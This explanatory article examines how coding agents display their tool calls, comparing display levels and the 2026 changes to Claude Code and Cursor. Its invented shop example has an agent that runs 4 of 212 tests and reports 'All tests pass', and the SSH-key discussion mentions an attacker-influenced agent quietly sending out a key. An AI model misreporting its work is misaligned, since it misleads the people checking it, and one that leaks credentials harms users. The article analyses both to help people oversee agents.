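# How coding and research agents display their tool calls, and which level of detail lets people check the work

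## What an agent run contains and how much of it a screen can show

Coding agents are programs in which a large language model works on software by itself, reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. Research agents work in much the same way with web searches and documents, and end with a written answer. An agent run is everything the agent does between receiving a request and returning a result, which can take dozens or hundreds of steps. The user sees only the display, which is the part of the run that the product puts on the screen, in a form its designers chose.

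An agent's steps are long and mostly dull, which makes it hard to choose what to display. Few people want to read forty source files to confirm that one bug is fixed. But errors occur in those same steps, and a person who never sees them has to trust the result or redo the work. Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right, and overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. A display helps against overreliance only if it lets people find errors with the time and effort they are willing to spend.

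### The loop and its records

A run starts with the user's request. The model writes a message, perhaps a plan or a remark, and a tool call, which specifies one action, such as reading a file, searching, editing or running a command, and its arguments (the path, the search term, the command line). The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the harness, an ordinary program around the model, does so and returns the tool result, which may be file contents, search hits or test output. The model reads the result and writes its next message. This repeats until the model needs no more tool calls and writes the closing report, which tells the user what it did and what resulted. The record of this sequence is the trace. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich,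 2026) analyses SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The sessions average about 61 tool calls each.

Coding products usually also show a diff, a line-by-line view of what changed in the files. Because a diff only compares the files before and after, it shows the code changes exactly but omits abandoned attempts, files the agent only read, and tests it ran.

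The text in a trace comes from two sources that deserve different amounts of trust. The harness records calls and results as they happen, while the agent writes its messages and closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich base their study on this difference. Because the agent does not write the log of calls, a researcher can use the log to check what the agent wrote. The two sources are not fully separate, since the model writes the arguments of every call and may have written the test whose output the harness records. Even so, a reader can compare the model's "all tests pass" in a closing report with the test program's "4 passed" in a tool result.

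The messages can still help with checking because they can contain assumptions that the agent states nowhere else. Luo and colleagues describe a case from cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects and lets developers register "hooks", their own functions for building objects of a given type. A coding agent had to add a conversion that keeps the valid fields when other fields fail. In its message at step 8, it wrote that the new code would still respect registered hooks. A second agent, reviewing the work with access to the trace, tested this by registering a hook that always returned 999, but the new code returned 1. The faulty lines were also visible in the diff, but the remark gave the reviewer a reason to run that test.

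### From tool call to screen

The harness and the screen are often separate programs, connected by a stream of small typed messages called events. Products may use private formats for these events, but two open protocols publicly document the approach.

AG-UI, the Agent User Interaction Protocol, covers agents inside applications generally. AG-UI's *Events* describes four kinds of event for a tool call. A start event gives the call an identifier and names the tool, which is enough for the front end (the program that draws the screen) to display a row. Argument events then deliver the arguments piece by piece, and an end event marks them as complete. According to AG-UI's *Tool Calls*, the front end must not act on the arguments until the end event arrives, since they may be incomplete. A result event then returns the output under the same identifier.

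The Agent Client Protocol, on which the editor makers Zed and JetBrains collaborate, connects coding agents to editors and similar clients. Each tool call has one record, which the agent keeps updating. In the draft of version 2, the protocol's *Tool Calls* lists the record's fields: a human-readable title, the tool's name, a broad kind such as "read" or "execute", a status, the content produced, the file locations involved, and the raw input and output.

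Neither protocol determines what the user sees. AG-UI's *Specification* explicitly excludes how an interface should render anything. A front end that has received three file reads can show three rows with paths, or one row that reads "Read 3 files". The single row is a collapsed view, a shorter form that the user can expand. Collapsing the steps loses no information if the front end received the details.

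The version 2 draft of the Agent Client Protocol recommends that agents report their tool calls but does not require it, and the only field a report must contain is the identifier. An agent can therefore follow the protocol by sending only a title and a status with the identifier, which leaves the user with a row that has no further details to open. Reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards its next message, can reach an AG-UI front end as a summary or as an encrypted block that the front end can store but not read.

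In AG-UI 1.0, the current release, a streamed tool result has no error field. A front end following the stream therefore cannot mark a call as failed until a later snapshot restates the messages, usually after the run. AG-UI's *Key Changes* lists an optional error field among the additions in the 1.1 draft, which no software kit implements yet. Even with the new field, AG-UI's guidance is that front ends should not take a missing error as proof of success.

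Titles also need care. The sample call in version 1 of Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* is titled "Reading configuration file", which is readable but doesn't identify the file.

### Five levels of detail

The level of detail is how much of each step the display shows before the user clicks anything. Following one run through all the levels is the easiest way to see how they differ.

The run is invented. A shop imports orders from its suppliers' files, and some orders end up with the wrong date, because the code guesses row by row whether the day or the month comes first. The owner asks a coding agent to fix the date parsing. The agent makes 12 tool calls and goes wrong in three places:

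- It reads `backup/import.yaml`, an outdated copy of the settings, and takes a month-first format from it. The current file, `config/import.yaml`, has the day first.
- It runs 4 of the project's 212 tests and reports that all tests pass.
- It mentions in passing, between two calls, that it will treat the timestamps as UTC. The suppliers write local time. Because of this assumption the agent adds no time-zone conversion.

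If the screen shows only the closing report, the owner reads "Fixed the date parsing in the importer. All tests pass." and has nothing to check it against.

A display with counts adds a line above the report: "Read 4 files, ran 2 searches, made 3 edits, ran 3 commands." The owner can now see that the agent ran commands, but all three faults are still hidden.

With named rows, each action gets a line with its target, or for a command the name of the program:

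```
Searched for "parse_date"
Read importer/dates.py
Read importer/orders.py
Searched for "date_format"
Read backup/import.yaml
Read tests/test_dates.py
Edited importer/dates.py
Ran pytest
Edited importer/dates.py
Edited importer/orders.py
Ran pytest
Ran git diff
```

An owner who knows the project may stop at the fifth row, but only if it shows the whole path. Both copies of the settings are named `import.yaml`, so a row that showed only the file name, or the title "Reading configuration file", would not show which copy the agent read.

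Rows with arguments and results add what the agent asked for and what came back. The last test run now looks like this:

```
Ran pytest -k parse_date
    4 passed, 208 deselected
```

The `-k` option runs only the tests whose names match a given expression, and the output gives the number left out, here 208. Some products print the full command even in a one-line row, so an experienced reader could suspect a partial run, but the number left out is in the result, not the command.

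The full trace adds the agent's messages, and among them the sentence "The timestamps carry no time zone, so I'll treat them as UTC."

| Fault | Level at which it first becomes visible | Does the diff alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated settings file | Named rows, if they give the whole path | Only to a reader who already knows the current date format |
| 4 of 212 tests run, "all tests pass" reported | Rows with arguments and results | No |
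| UTC assumed | Full trace | No, since the fault is a conversion that the agent never wrote |

The diff does contain the month-first format, but as a string in the code that looks like any other date format. A reader could also notice that the new code doesn't handle time zones, but only if they thought of time zones on their own.

These levels are ordered to make displays easier to compare, but real products do not follow that order. A product can print every message in full while it collapses the tool calls into counts, so its users could catch the UTC assumption but would miss the settings file. "Visible" here means only that the evidence is on the screen, and it is much less certain that anyone reads it.

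Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information each view in a similar series holds. They used traces of a coding agent working on 37 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python projects. Each session had four stages (investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk), with a report after each. A model wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained, and a model acting as the reader answered them from each view in turn.

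| What the reader received | Mean length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports and the messages between calls | 7,533 | 54.5% |
| The same, with a header for each execution step | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Everything the terminal showed by default | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
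| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The headers, which are close to named rows, add 9.4 percentage points for about 5,500 extra characters. Going from the terminal's default view, where long outputs may appear cut or collapsed, to the full context without reasoning adds 15.4 points for about 82,000. Per character, the headers add roughly nine times as much. The views differ in form as well as length, so the comparison is inexact, but short rows do seem to add much more for their length than the full context does.

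The percentages have limits. The model drew its questions from the trace, which favours readers of the trace. The reader was also a model, and a person might lose interest before finishing 167,000 characters, so the figures measure what each view contains rather than what a person would get from it. The small gain from the messages, 2.5 points, is an average over many kinds of question, so it doesn't show how often a single remark like the one about UTC is what matters.

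In another experiment, Xu and colleagues picked 99 questions where the report mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail for an answer. Adding one more mention made no detectable difference, but adding evidence from the tool calls and results raised accuracy by 18.9 points over the mention alone. They chose that evidence with the correct answer in view, which inflates the gain. Still, the experiment suggests that showing a step's result helps more than naming the step, as in the example where "4 passed, 208 deselected" gives evidence that "Ran pytest" does not.

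### Steering during a run and checking after it

People use a display for two purposes, which need different details. One is to steer the agent during a run: to stop it, correct it, or refuse a command. To do this, the user needs to know what the agent is doing now, to which file, and whether anything dangerous comes next. Several fields in Agent Client Protocol help with this. The status distinguishes waiting calls from running ones, and the file locations let an editor follow the agent from file to file. In the version 2 draft, a user can also cancel one slow call without ending the rest of the work. When the agent asks for permission, the user should be approving the actual action rather than a friendly title. The draft advises clients to show commands and paths in full and to present the request's title as text from the agent.

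After a run ends, the user can only check the work. The order of events and the status of each call matter less by then, and the results matter more, because the user is checking whether the agent's closing report is true. The user can compare the report with the diff and the session log, which is the stored trace of the run. If the agent runs in the background, on a remote machine while the user does something else, the user may only ever check the work afterwards.

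Two of the shop owner's three faults were easier to correct during the run. Someone watching the fifth call could have written "wrong settings file" before the agent had edited anything, and could have corrected the UTC assumption just as easily. Correcting either one after the run takes another round of edits and tests. The third fault, the test claim, could not have been caught early, because "4 passed, 208 deselected" was no sign of trouble during the run. Running a few relevant tests first is good practice. That output became evidence of a fault only when the agent wrote "All tests pass", and the owner has to see both lines to notice the problem.

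## Claude Code: file names replaced by counts

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. It runs mainly in a terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands. Until January 2026 it gave each file read and each search a row of its own, so the shop owner could have seen the agent open `backup/import.yaml` and stopped it. Version 2.1.20, which *Claude Code v2.1.20* (2026) dates to 27 January, folded those rows into counts. In simplified form, the first six calls of the shop owner's run went from this:

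```
Searched for "parse_date"
Read importer/dates.py
Read importer/orders.py
Searched for "date_format"
Read backup/import.yaml
Read tests/test_dates.py
```

to this:

```
Searched for 2 patterns (ctrl+o to expand)
Read 4 files (ctrl+o to expand)
```

According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch that restores the file names, Claude Code still extracts the paths and shows them as a hint while the calls run, then drops them when the row collapses. With the patch, the line becomes "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". That is 49 characters instead of 12, which still fits on one line of an 80-column terminal. If the agent reads more than three files, the patch limits the line's length by printing only the last file and the number of others.

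### Anthropic's reasons

A user's critique of the change drew 393 comments after WXLCKNO (2026) posted it on 11 February to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts there as bcherny, wrote the main defence of the change.

Cherny wrote that when Anthropic released Claude Code, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas Opus 4.6, which he was using in February 2026, often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Longer runs contain more tool calls, and users had told Anthropic that the output overwhelmed them. Terminals make this worse because they have one font size and little room, and some draw text slowly. Cherny thought the screen should show the most relevant things and keep the rest easy to get to, since people want to pick out particular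 tool calls and file edits. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release, and he reported that most users preferred it.

One commenter asked why Claude Code should print "Read 4 files" at all, when a spinner would be just as informative. Cherny replied that Anthropic might hide more once people had more reason to trust future models, but that for now users should keep some understanding of what the model was doing.

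It is hard to see how a count gives them that. A critic in the discussion under Cherny's post conceded that it works as a progress indicator, but "Read foo.cpp and bar.h" takes up almost the same space and also lets users see whether the agent is looking in the right part of the code. Saving space would be a stronger reason for using counts if Claude Code used less space elsewhere. The commenter gwern, who had watched someone else use it for an hour or two, found the screen full of bouncing symbols and invented verbs such as "Fleeblegurbigating..." and thought it had room for file names.

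It is also odd to collapse reads first, because they don't appear in the diff. A user who misses an edit can still find it there, but once a read's row has collapsed, the user has to open a more detailed view or the session log to find the file name.

### What people had used the names for

Users repeatedly brought up interrupting the agent. In the replies to Cherny, steinnes described watching which files Claude was reading and interrupting to add a little context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that count towards a user's bill or quota. Another user, ivanb, used to stop the agent after seeing it open the wrong memory file, one of the notes it consults for background. jarjoura complained of having to wait for the final diff, by which time a run had cost $5 to $10.

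The fullest account came from btown, a chief technology officer who works across a large shared codebase. Several unrelated parts of the codebase may contain files with "payment" or "onboarding" in their names, and btown saw a model go to the wrong part at least once a day. To catch this, btown wanted to see which files the agent opened first, confirm that they belonged to the right part of the business, and then switch to another task. This check takes about three seconds and requires only the file paths.

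These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, and none of them timed anything or counted the errors they caught. The mechanism is still plausible. It is the same as in the example of the shop owner's fifth call, and it fits what Xu and colleagues measured for short step headers.

The security argument for showing file names is weaker, at least in its simplest form. A user, espeed, had noticed Claude Code reading an SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and had reported it to Anthropic on 8 January 2026. espeed argued that hiding file names would mask that kind of problem. Another commenter, dns_snek, called relying on displayed file names the worst possible way to approach security. By the time the name appears, the agent has already read the key, and an agent under an attacker's influence could write an innocent-looking test that reads the key and sends it to the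 attacker without displaying anything suspicious. Wowfunhappy answered that administrators keep logs even though logs don't stop attacks. Both have a point, because displaying a file name can't protect the key, but espeed only learned the extent of the problem by seeing one.

The names also let a developer who had been away for ten minutes scroll up and see which files the agent had accessed. The patch's page gives a related reason for the patch, which is that the collapsed rows made a session's history harder to skim. Brief hints during the run don't help someone who wasn't watching. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, described a user-built program that recovers the names from local session logs as a middle ground between the counts and the full output.

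The most serious objection came from ctoth, the technology chief of an accessibility company, who uses a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on the screen aloud. In ctoth's words, "Sighted users lost convenience. I lost the ability to trust the tool." Cherny's design relies on progressive disclosure, which means showing a little and letting people open more if they want it. Sighted users who open too much can skip to the interesting line, but screen-reader users hear the lines one after another, so every extra line takes time. The old rows had given ctoth a usable amount of detail, including paths and search patterns. After the update, ctoth had to choose between a count, which was no help, and a verbose mode that read out reasoning, file contents and the output of subagents, which are secondary agents that the main one starts for part of a job.

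### A new meaning for verbose mode

Anthropic's fix changed what verbose mode did. On 10 January, before the update, a user's tip called *Verbose mode* (2026) had recommended the mode because it printed all of Claude's thinking, which made it easier to notice when a session was going wrong. Users could turn it on with a command-line option, in the settings, or by pressing Ctrl+O. Cherny explained in the thread that, after the fix, the command-line option and Ctrl+O had different effects.

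| View | Before version 2.1.20 | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A row for each file and search | Counts |
| Verbose mode | Full output, including the model's thinking | File paths and search patterns |
| Ctrl+O | Switched verbose mode on and off | Opens a fuller transcript with thinking, subagent output and hook output |

(Hooks are scripts that the user sets to run at certain points in a session.)

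The new verbose mode was close to what most of the critics had asked for, but many of them didn't realise it. When adastra22 protested that nobody wanted whole file contents, only paths, another user replied that as of version 2.1.39 verbose mode showed the files read, the search patterns and a token count, but no file contents. The mode's name had misled people, and so had the screen, which according to one user showed "ctrl + o for verbose output" although that shortcut no longer opened verbose mode. Cherny conceded that Anthropic probably should have renamed the mode.

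The explanation did not resolve every complaint. People who had relied on the old verbose mode now got less detail from it, and adastra22 had scripts that used its output for logging. A user called extr found that Ctrl+O showed detailed output for only the last four messages in the full transcript and hid the rest behind a second shortcut, Ctrl+E. Cherny blamed slow terminals and promised to try 10 to 20 messages. Others objected that the transcript did not update live, which made it useless for catching an agent's mistakes as they happened, and that they lost their place when they switched to it. They lost their place because Ctrl+O moves the user to a separate screen. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* notes this difference between Claude Code and Qwen Code, a rival terminal agent that expands the rows in place.

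Cherny pointed ctoth to the new verbose mode, which he said would speak only the file paths, as the old default had. If so, the mode restored what the update had removed, but ctoth and everyone else had to find the setting first. The user dinp had noticed the names disappear but didn't know that an option would bring them back, and asked for an on-screen message pointing it out. People who never saw the old rows need such a message most, since they have no reason to look for the setting.

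### What do most users want?

Both sides claimed to speak for ordinary users. Cherny cited the month of internal use and said that most users preferred the result, but he gave no figures and did not explain how Anthropic had asked them. Anthropic's engineers are also unusual users, because they know the product and its models better than most people and can ask the person who built a feature what it does. Cherny wrote in the same post that the team could no longer design for itself because so many outside engineers now depended on Claude Code, which is a good reason to be careful with an internal trial.

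The critics' recorded support was small. The patch's page lists 184 reactions to the issue about the missing names on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports, so at most 184 people reacted. For comparison, a commenter in the thread wrote that the most popular request for Claude Code, support for a shared format for instructions to agents, had 2,550 votes and the next had 563. The reaction count doesn't show how many other people agreed with the critics or never noticed the change.

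Some developers didn't mind the change, including one who wrote in the discussion of Cherny's post that they spent a lot of time with Claude Code. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic had hard evidence that users respond better to less information, and a third vouched for such experiments based on experience elsewhere. Neither cited a figure for Claude Code.

On this evidence Cherny may well be right that most people prefer the shorter display, but that wouldn't make it better for checking. A user who never reads the rows will prefer a screen without them, and will also miss the wrong settings file. To measure how the counts affect checking, Anthropic would have to compare how often people stop a misdirected run with each display, or how much work they throw away afterwards. It has published no such comparison. The majority's preference also doesn't settle whether to show the names. Users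 who ignore the line will hardly care whether it holds 12 characters or 49, but btown needs the longer line to do a three-second check.

Cherny's argument about better models deserves more weight than the critics gave it. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that when she used the first version in early 2025, she had to read every permission prompt carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. If an agent opens the wrong file less often, checking each row is less likely to reveal a mistake. But runs have also grown longer, and an early mistake can waste far more time in a two-hour run than in a 30-second one. Which effect is larger depends on the work. The commenter Grimblewald, who works between several academic fields, reported that Claude still needed correction at nearly every step there, and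 that sessions just used up the quota when its reasoning was hidden.

### Reasoning text and the rest of 2026

Claude Code continued to show less by default that spring. Version 2.1.75 hid messages from hooks that run in the background unless the user turned on verbose mode or opened the transcript, according to Anthropic's release notes. A larger change came around the start of April, when Claude Code stopped showing thinking summaries, which are condensed versions of the model's reasoning, by default in interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) lists this change among the minor items. Users can restore the summaries with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

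When a user complained about the quality of Claude's reasoning, Cherny wrote that Anthropic hid the thinking "since most people don't look at it", and that leaving out the summaries also made responses faster. The model still reasoned as before; only the display had changed. He again gave no figure to show that most people don't look. The claim is plausible, but since the February fix users had needed to press Ctrl+O to see any thinking on a separate screen. Few people take that extra step, so the fact that they didn't look is little evidence of what they would do if the thinking were in view.

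Users disagreed about how useful the thinking was. In the February thread, trb called it very useful, having often seen the model conclude that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them, which was a good time to step in. jarjoura disliked the new display but found that the thinking was mostly the model talking to itself about rules, and could do little with it. The shop owner's UTC mistake would still have been visible after this change, because the agent mentioned it in an ordinary message. If the agent had dealt with it only in its reasoning, the default display would not have shown it.

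Hiding the agent's thinking removes more information than hiding the file names. Claude Code still records which files the agent read in the session log, so a user's home-made tool could recover them. But when the thinking is hidden, the transcripts stored on the user's machine don't contain the raw thinking either. A user who becomes suspicious the next day can find out which settings file the agent opened, but not why it chose that one.

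By May the business press was covering the missing reasoning. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some developers felt pushed out of the programming process as agents produced code for hours or days. They asked who was accountable for work done with so little supervision, and pointed out that recent versions no longer displayed the model's ongoing reasoning. Wu told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure". Even if it is, an agent can still repair the wrong module, and the developers who wanted to follow its reasoning were worried about that too. The report is based on what some attendees said and doesn't measure how common the worry was.

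Anthropic did give users more control over the views. Version 2.1.107, from the first half of April, had a setting called `viewMode` that fixes the view in which a session starts. According to *add viewMode setting, 5 new env vars, fix teammateMode default*, an update to a copy of the documentation, the choices were default, verbose and focus. Someone who wants file names can therefore set verbose once. Anthropic also weakened the technical justification for short transcripts when, in the same week that it turned off the thinking summaries, it introduced an optional new way of drawing the screen that avoids flicker and handles long conversations more smoothly.

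Screen-reader users waited longer. In March, Sébastien Hinderer's *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* (2026) described a more basic obstacle. Claude Code drew its own cursor, which screen readers could not easily track, so blind users didn't know where they were in the text they were typing. Users had reported this three times, and each time the issue was closed and locked. Anthropic added a screen reader mode in mid-July (*Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026*, 2026). It replaces boxes, animations and redrawn lines with plain labelled text that a screen reader speaks in order, and users have to switch it on, as Anthropic's documentation explains. This deals with the cursor and with text that changes while it is being read. It doesn't by itself meet ctoth's objection, because "Read 3 files" still leaves out the file paths, and ctoth needs both the linear text and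 the paths.

In later versions, Ctrl+O still opens the separate transcript, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode* documentation. None of the additions and changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for 31 October to 10 November restores file names to the default view or turns thinking summaries back on. However, subagents, whose output had drawn complaints since February, became easier to inspect. On 3 November, Anthropic added a notice that appears when the automatic safety check returns no answer about a subagent's tool call. The main view previously showed nothing in such cases. Since 6 November, the task list has also kept a row for each subagent that finished earlier in the session, so users can reopen it and send it a message.

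Permissions have moved the other way, towards more detail. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked calls that the user can go back and approve. Since 30 October, it has refused the approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if that's only because the terminal window is too short.

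## Cursor: density settings and grouped exploration steps

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. According to Faisal's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Most user and staff comments about its display use the old name. Anthropic responded to complaints about missing file names in Claude Code by changing what one mode did, while Cursor's developers added settings. In about a year, Cursor went from one on/off switch to three graded levels. None of these levels shows which files the agent read or keeps finished work open.

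### From a switch to three levels

Cursor added a compact chat mode in version 1.4, on 6 August 2025. Cursor's *Improved Agent tools, steerability, and usage visibility* (2025) describes how the mode hides the tool icons, collapses diffs and hides the input box when nobody is typing. Cursor suggested it for long sessions with many tool calls. Users had to turn it on in the settings, so the longer view remained the default.

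The same release made it easier to steer the agent. A message typed during a run used to wait until the agent had finished, but after the release it usually reached the agent after the current tool call. The shop owner's correction about the settings file would therefore arrive one step after the agent read the file, but the owner would only know to send it if the row showed the path.

In Cursor 2.3, the rows for file reads sometimes lost the file name. Rafael_Uzarowski (2026), in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, reported on Cursor's user forum that rows showed the name during a read but only the word "Read" afterwards. A staff member called this a regression, meaning an update had broken a working feature, and passed it on for repair. Staff suspected an add-on that made many tool calls, and another user suspected long file paths, but the cause remained unclear.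 At least one row in the same chat kept its file name. Cursor's staff treated the change as a bug, at least at that point, whereas Anthropic made nearly the same change to Claude Code on purpose.

In March, rsb (2026) complained in *Uncompacting agent command execution* that version 2.6.11 had cut each command the agent ran to a single line, which users had to expand one at a time. Cursor staff pointed to the "Collapse Auto-Run Commands" setting, which covers commands the agent runs without asking first. rsb had looked through the settings before posting and missed it. After switching it off, rsb suggested that it should be off by default, which implies that Cursor had shipped it on.

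Version 3.4, in May 2026, introduced the graded setting. Cursor's *Full-screen Tabs and Compact Chats* calls it tool call density and defines three levels:

- Compact shows concise results and very little of the tool activity.
- Balanced adds the important intermediate steps.
- Detailed gives nearly complete step-by-step context.

The levels first appeared in the Agents Window, a separate screen for running many agents at once, which Cursor added alongside the ordinary editor in version 3. The editor has a similar setting called "Conversation Density". In *Cursor Settings are split between Agent and Editor*, a staff member told dallasthill that changing a setting that exists in both windows mostly changes it in both. The density setting is still harder to find because it has a different name and menu in each window.

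Cursor defines its density settings by how much they show. It doesn't explain which steps count as important or what "nearly complete" leaves out, and a user had to file a bug report to find out.

### The rule behind "Detailed"

In July, the user rsb updated to version 3.10.20, chose Detailed, and still found tool calls under a row labelled "Explored N tools", which took several clicks to open fully. rsb reported this as a fault in *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting* (2026). A staff member, mohitjain, replied that the setting worked but covered less than rsb expected. Detailed shows file edits and terminal commands inline instead of in groups. File reads, text searches, directory listings, web searches and web fetches are grouped under the "Explored" row at every density setting.

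mohitjain first wrote that calls to MCP tools were an exception. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside software such as issue trackers and databases. These calls supposedly had rows of their own. rsb had seen them disappear, and mohitjain later conceded the point: MCP calls fold into the "Explored" row too, even at Detailed.

| Kind of action | Display at Detailed | Does the project's diff show it? |
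|---|---|---|
| File edit | Inline | Yes |
| Terminal command | Inline | Only its changes to project files |
| File read, search or web fetch | Folded into "Explored N tools" | No |
| MCP call | Folded into "Explored N tools" | Only its changes to project files |

Apart from the MCP calls, Cursor seems to have decided that actions which change something deserve more space than actions which only look, though staff did not put it that way. The idea is sensible, because a bad edit can break the program and a bad command can delete files, while a read changes nothing. Reads and searches are also numerous. They make up half of the shop owner's 12 calls, and a run on a large codebase may open dozens of files before the first edit.

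However, Cursor groups actions by tool, which doesn't reliably show whether an action changed anything. One MCP call may look up a customer's record and another may delete it, but both would be grouped under "Explored". `git diff` gets its own row because it runs in the terminal, even though it only prints differences. Detailed hides the path to the outdated settings because the shop owner's agent opened them with its file-reading tool. It would have shown the path if the agent had used `cat backup/import.yaml`, a terminal command that prints the file.

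With command output expanded, the run would look roughly like this at Detailed:

```
Explored 6 tools
Edited importer/dates.py
Ran pytest
Edited importer/dates.py
Edited importer/orders.py
Ran pytest -k parse_date
    4 passed, 208 deselected
Ran git diff
```

This display suits the test claim because the owner can read "4 passed, 208 deselected" without clicking, whereas Claude Code's counts hide that line.

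The display is no better than a count for catching the wrong settings file, and arguably worse, since Claude Code at least separates four reads from two searches. The inline edit shows the month-first format, but too late for the easy correction that was possible after the fifth call. Like the diff, it helps only an owner who remembers how the suppliers write dates. The rule doesn't account for the fact that reading a file affects what the agent writes next, even though it changes nothing on the disk.

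The reads that Cursor folds, like those in Claude Code, do not appear in any diff. Edits already have a second display in the Agents Window, where a Review button opens file-level diffs in a separate tab, according to a staff reply in *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*. For checking the work, a one-line row with the path of each read would probably be more useful than a second copy of each diff.

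Not every user who wanted more detail needed to see the file reads. abdoomalik wrote in *Not being able to see what the agent is doing* that the agent began with a wrong assumption in almost 5 of 10 requests, then changed the wrong files and built more code on top of them. Previously, abdoomalik had watched for this and stopped the run early. Staff replied that the agent's reasoning still streamed live behind a collapsed "Thinking" row, and recommended the Detailed setting. abdoomalik switched to it and was satisfied. Inline edits may be enough for someone watching for changes to the wrong files, as long as they are at the screen when the first one appears. rsb wanted to supervise what the agent was reading and searching, but Cursor had no setting for that.

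### Packages in the system Python

The case for showing commands is stronger, and the best example is in rsb's thread from March. rsb's project had a virtual environment for its tests, a private folder of Python packages that other programs don't use. The agent didn't detect it and installed pytest, the testing program, and several other packages into the system Python. The whole machine shares that copy, and on Linux parts of the operating system may depend on it. Cursor had collapsed the command output, and rsb wrote that seeing it would have been enough to stop the agent in time.

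The project's diff could not have revealed this mistake, because the agent had changed the machine, not the project's files. A developer who reviewed every edited line would have approved the work. This is a good reason to give commands more space than edits, regardless of how common such accidents are.

We can't tell from one forum post how common such incidents are or whether open output prevents them. rsb might have been looking at another window while the packages were installing. People whose agents did the same thing in full view had no reason to post about collapsed rows, so their cases are missing. rsb was also annoyed and already knew what to look for when describing what would have happened with open output.

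The post also leaves open how much of a command Cursor needs to show. When pip, Python's usual installer, finishes, its success message names the packages but normally not the copy of Python that received them. The warning sign for rsb would have been that the agent was installing pytest when the project already had it. A row with the complete command, `pip install pytest`, might have shown that just as well as the full output. In other cases, such as the shop owner's 208 deselected tests, only the output shows the problem.

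By 13 April, the setting that rsb found had stopped working, and Cursor 3.0.16 was collapsing commands again even though rsb had the option switched off. Staff confirmed the regression and fixed it. rsb then noticed that the terminal panel stayed closed until a command printed something, which made it hard to follow a command that was running without output. Staff treated this as a separate bug. An update can break a display setting that people rely on to check the agent's work, and they will only find out by noticing that something is missing.

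### "Worked for 2m 33s"

From July, Cursor also began to collapse finished work. zanawar (2026), in *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat*, described how version 3.10.20 hid the edits from a completed plan behind a small, pale line such as "Worked for 2m 33s", which looked like plain text until the user hovered over it. Adnan_Boz (2026), in *Work history auto-collapse (v 3.14+)*, found that by version 3.14.7, built on 30 July, sending a follow-up prompt collapsed the whole previous turn under its "Worked for" header at every density setting.

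Staff said in both threads that this was intentional. Agents now work longer on their own, and Cursor wanted to avoid overwhelming users with changes. Users could open the earlier work with one click, and a header stayed open for the rest of the session after they clicked it.

Folding during a run and folding after a follow-up prompt cause different problems. During a run, the user loses time because they either don't see the wrong file until the agent has used it or lose their place. In *Persistent Thought Bubble Expansion Controls*, for example, reasoning blocks that users had opened closed again while they were still reading. But users can still review the work when the run ends.

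Users who send a follow-up prompt often want to see the earlier work again. Adnan_Boz wrote that agents never got anything right the first time, so nearly every follow-up was a request for a fix. To judge a fix, a person has to compare the new edit or test output with the old one, but Cursor folds the old turn when the user sends the follow-up. Some follow-ups accept the work and move on to the next task, which makes the old turn clutter. Cursor folds the old turn in both cases.

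Suppose the shop owner notices that a week's orders have the day and month swapped, and writes "The dates are still wrong" in the same chat. Cursor then folds the first turn under a "Worked for" header. The owner has to open that header, then "Explored 6 tools", and perhaps individual rows below that, to find out where the month-first format came from. In a chat with ten finished turns, they must also guess which header to open, because a duration doesn't show what the turn contains.

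zanawar's complaint was about the label as well. Sometimes the agent only talked and changed nothing, and zanawar used to notice this at once, since there were no edits in the chat. With "Worked for 2m 33s" on the screen, the same check took a click. Another user in the thread pointed out that git, the program that tracks changes to a project's files, could answer the question, but wanted to see the answer without having to ask. Here even a count in Claude Code's style would help. "Edited 3 files" would have told zanawar what the duration did not.

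Adnan_Boz supported the complaint with the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate that short-term memory holds about four chunks, and with Pirolli and Card's information foraging theory, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. Adnan_Boz used these to propose keeping the last three or four interactions open, compacting the history after about ten, and collapsing it further after about thirty. The numbers don't follow from Cowan's estimate, because a chunk is an item held in mind, and one agent turn with a dozen edits is far more than that. The case for making recent work the easiest to reach doesn't depend on those numbers. Cursor's folding makes recent work harder to reach, because the turn it closes is always the latest finished one.

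Some users want more folding. In *Add option to collapse code suggestions*, one user described scrolling past several long files in the Agents Window to find the right one, and asked for a way to collapse the code blocks. Cursor could meet both requests by letting users choose what folds and keeping open whatever they have opened. Several people in zanawar's thread asked for such an option.

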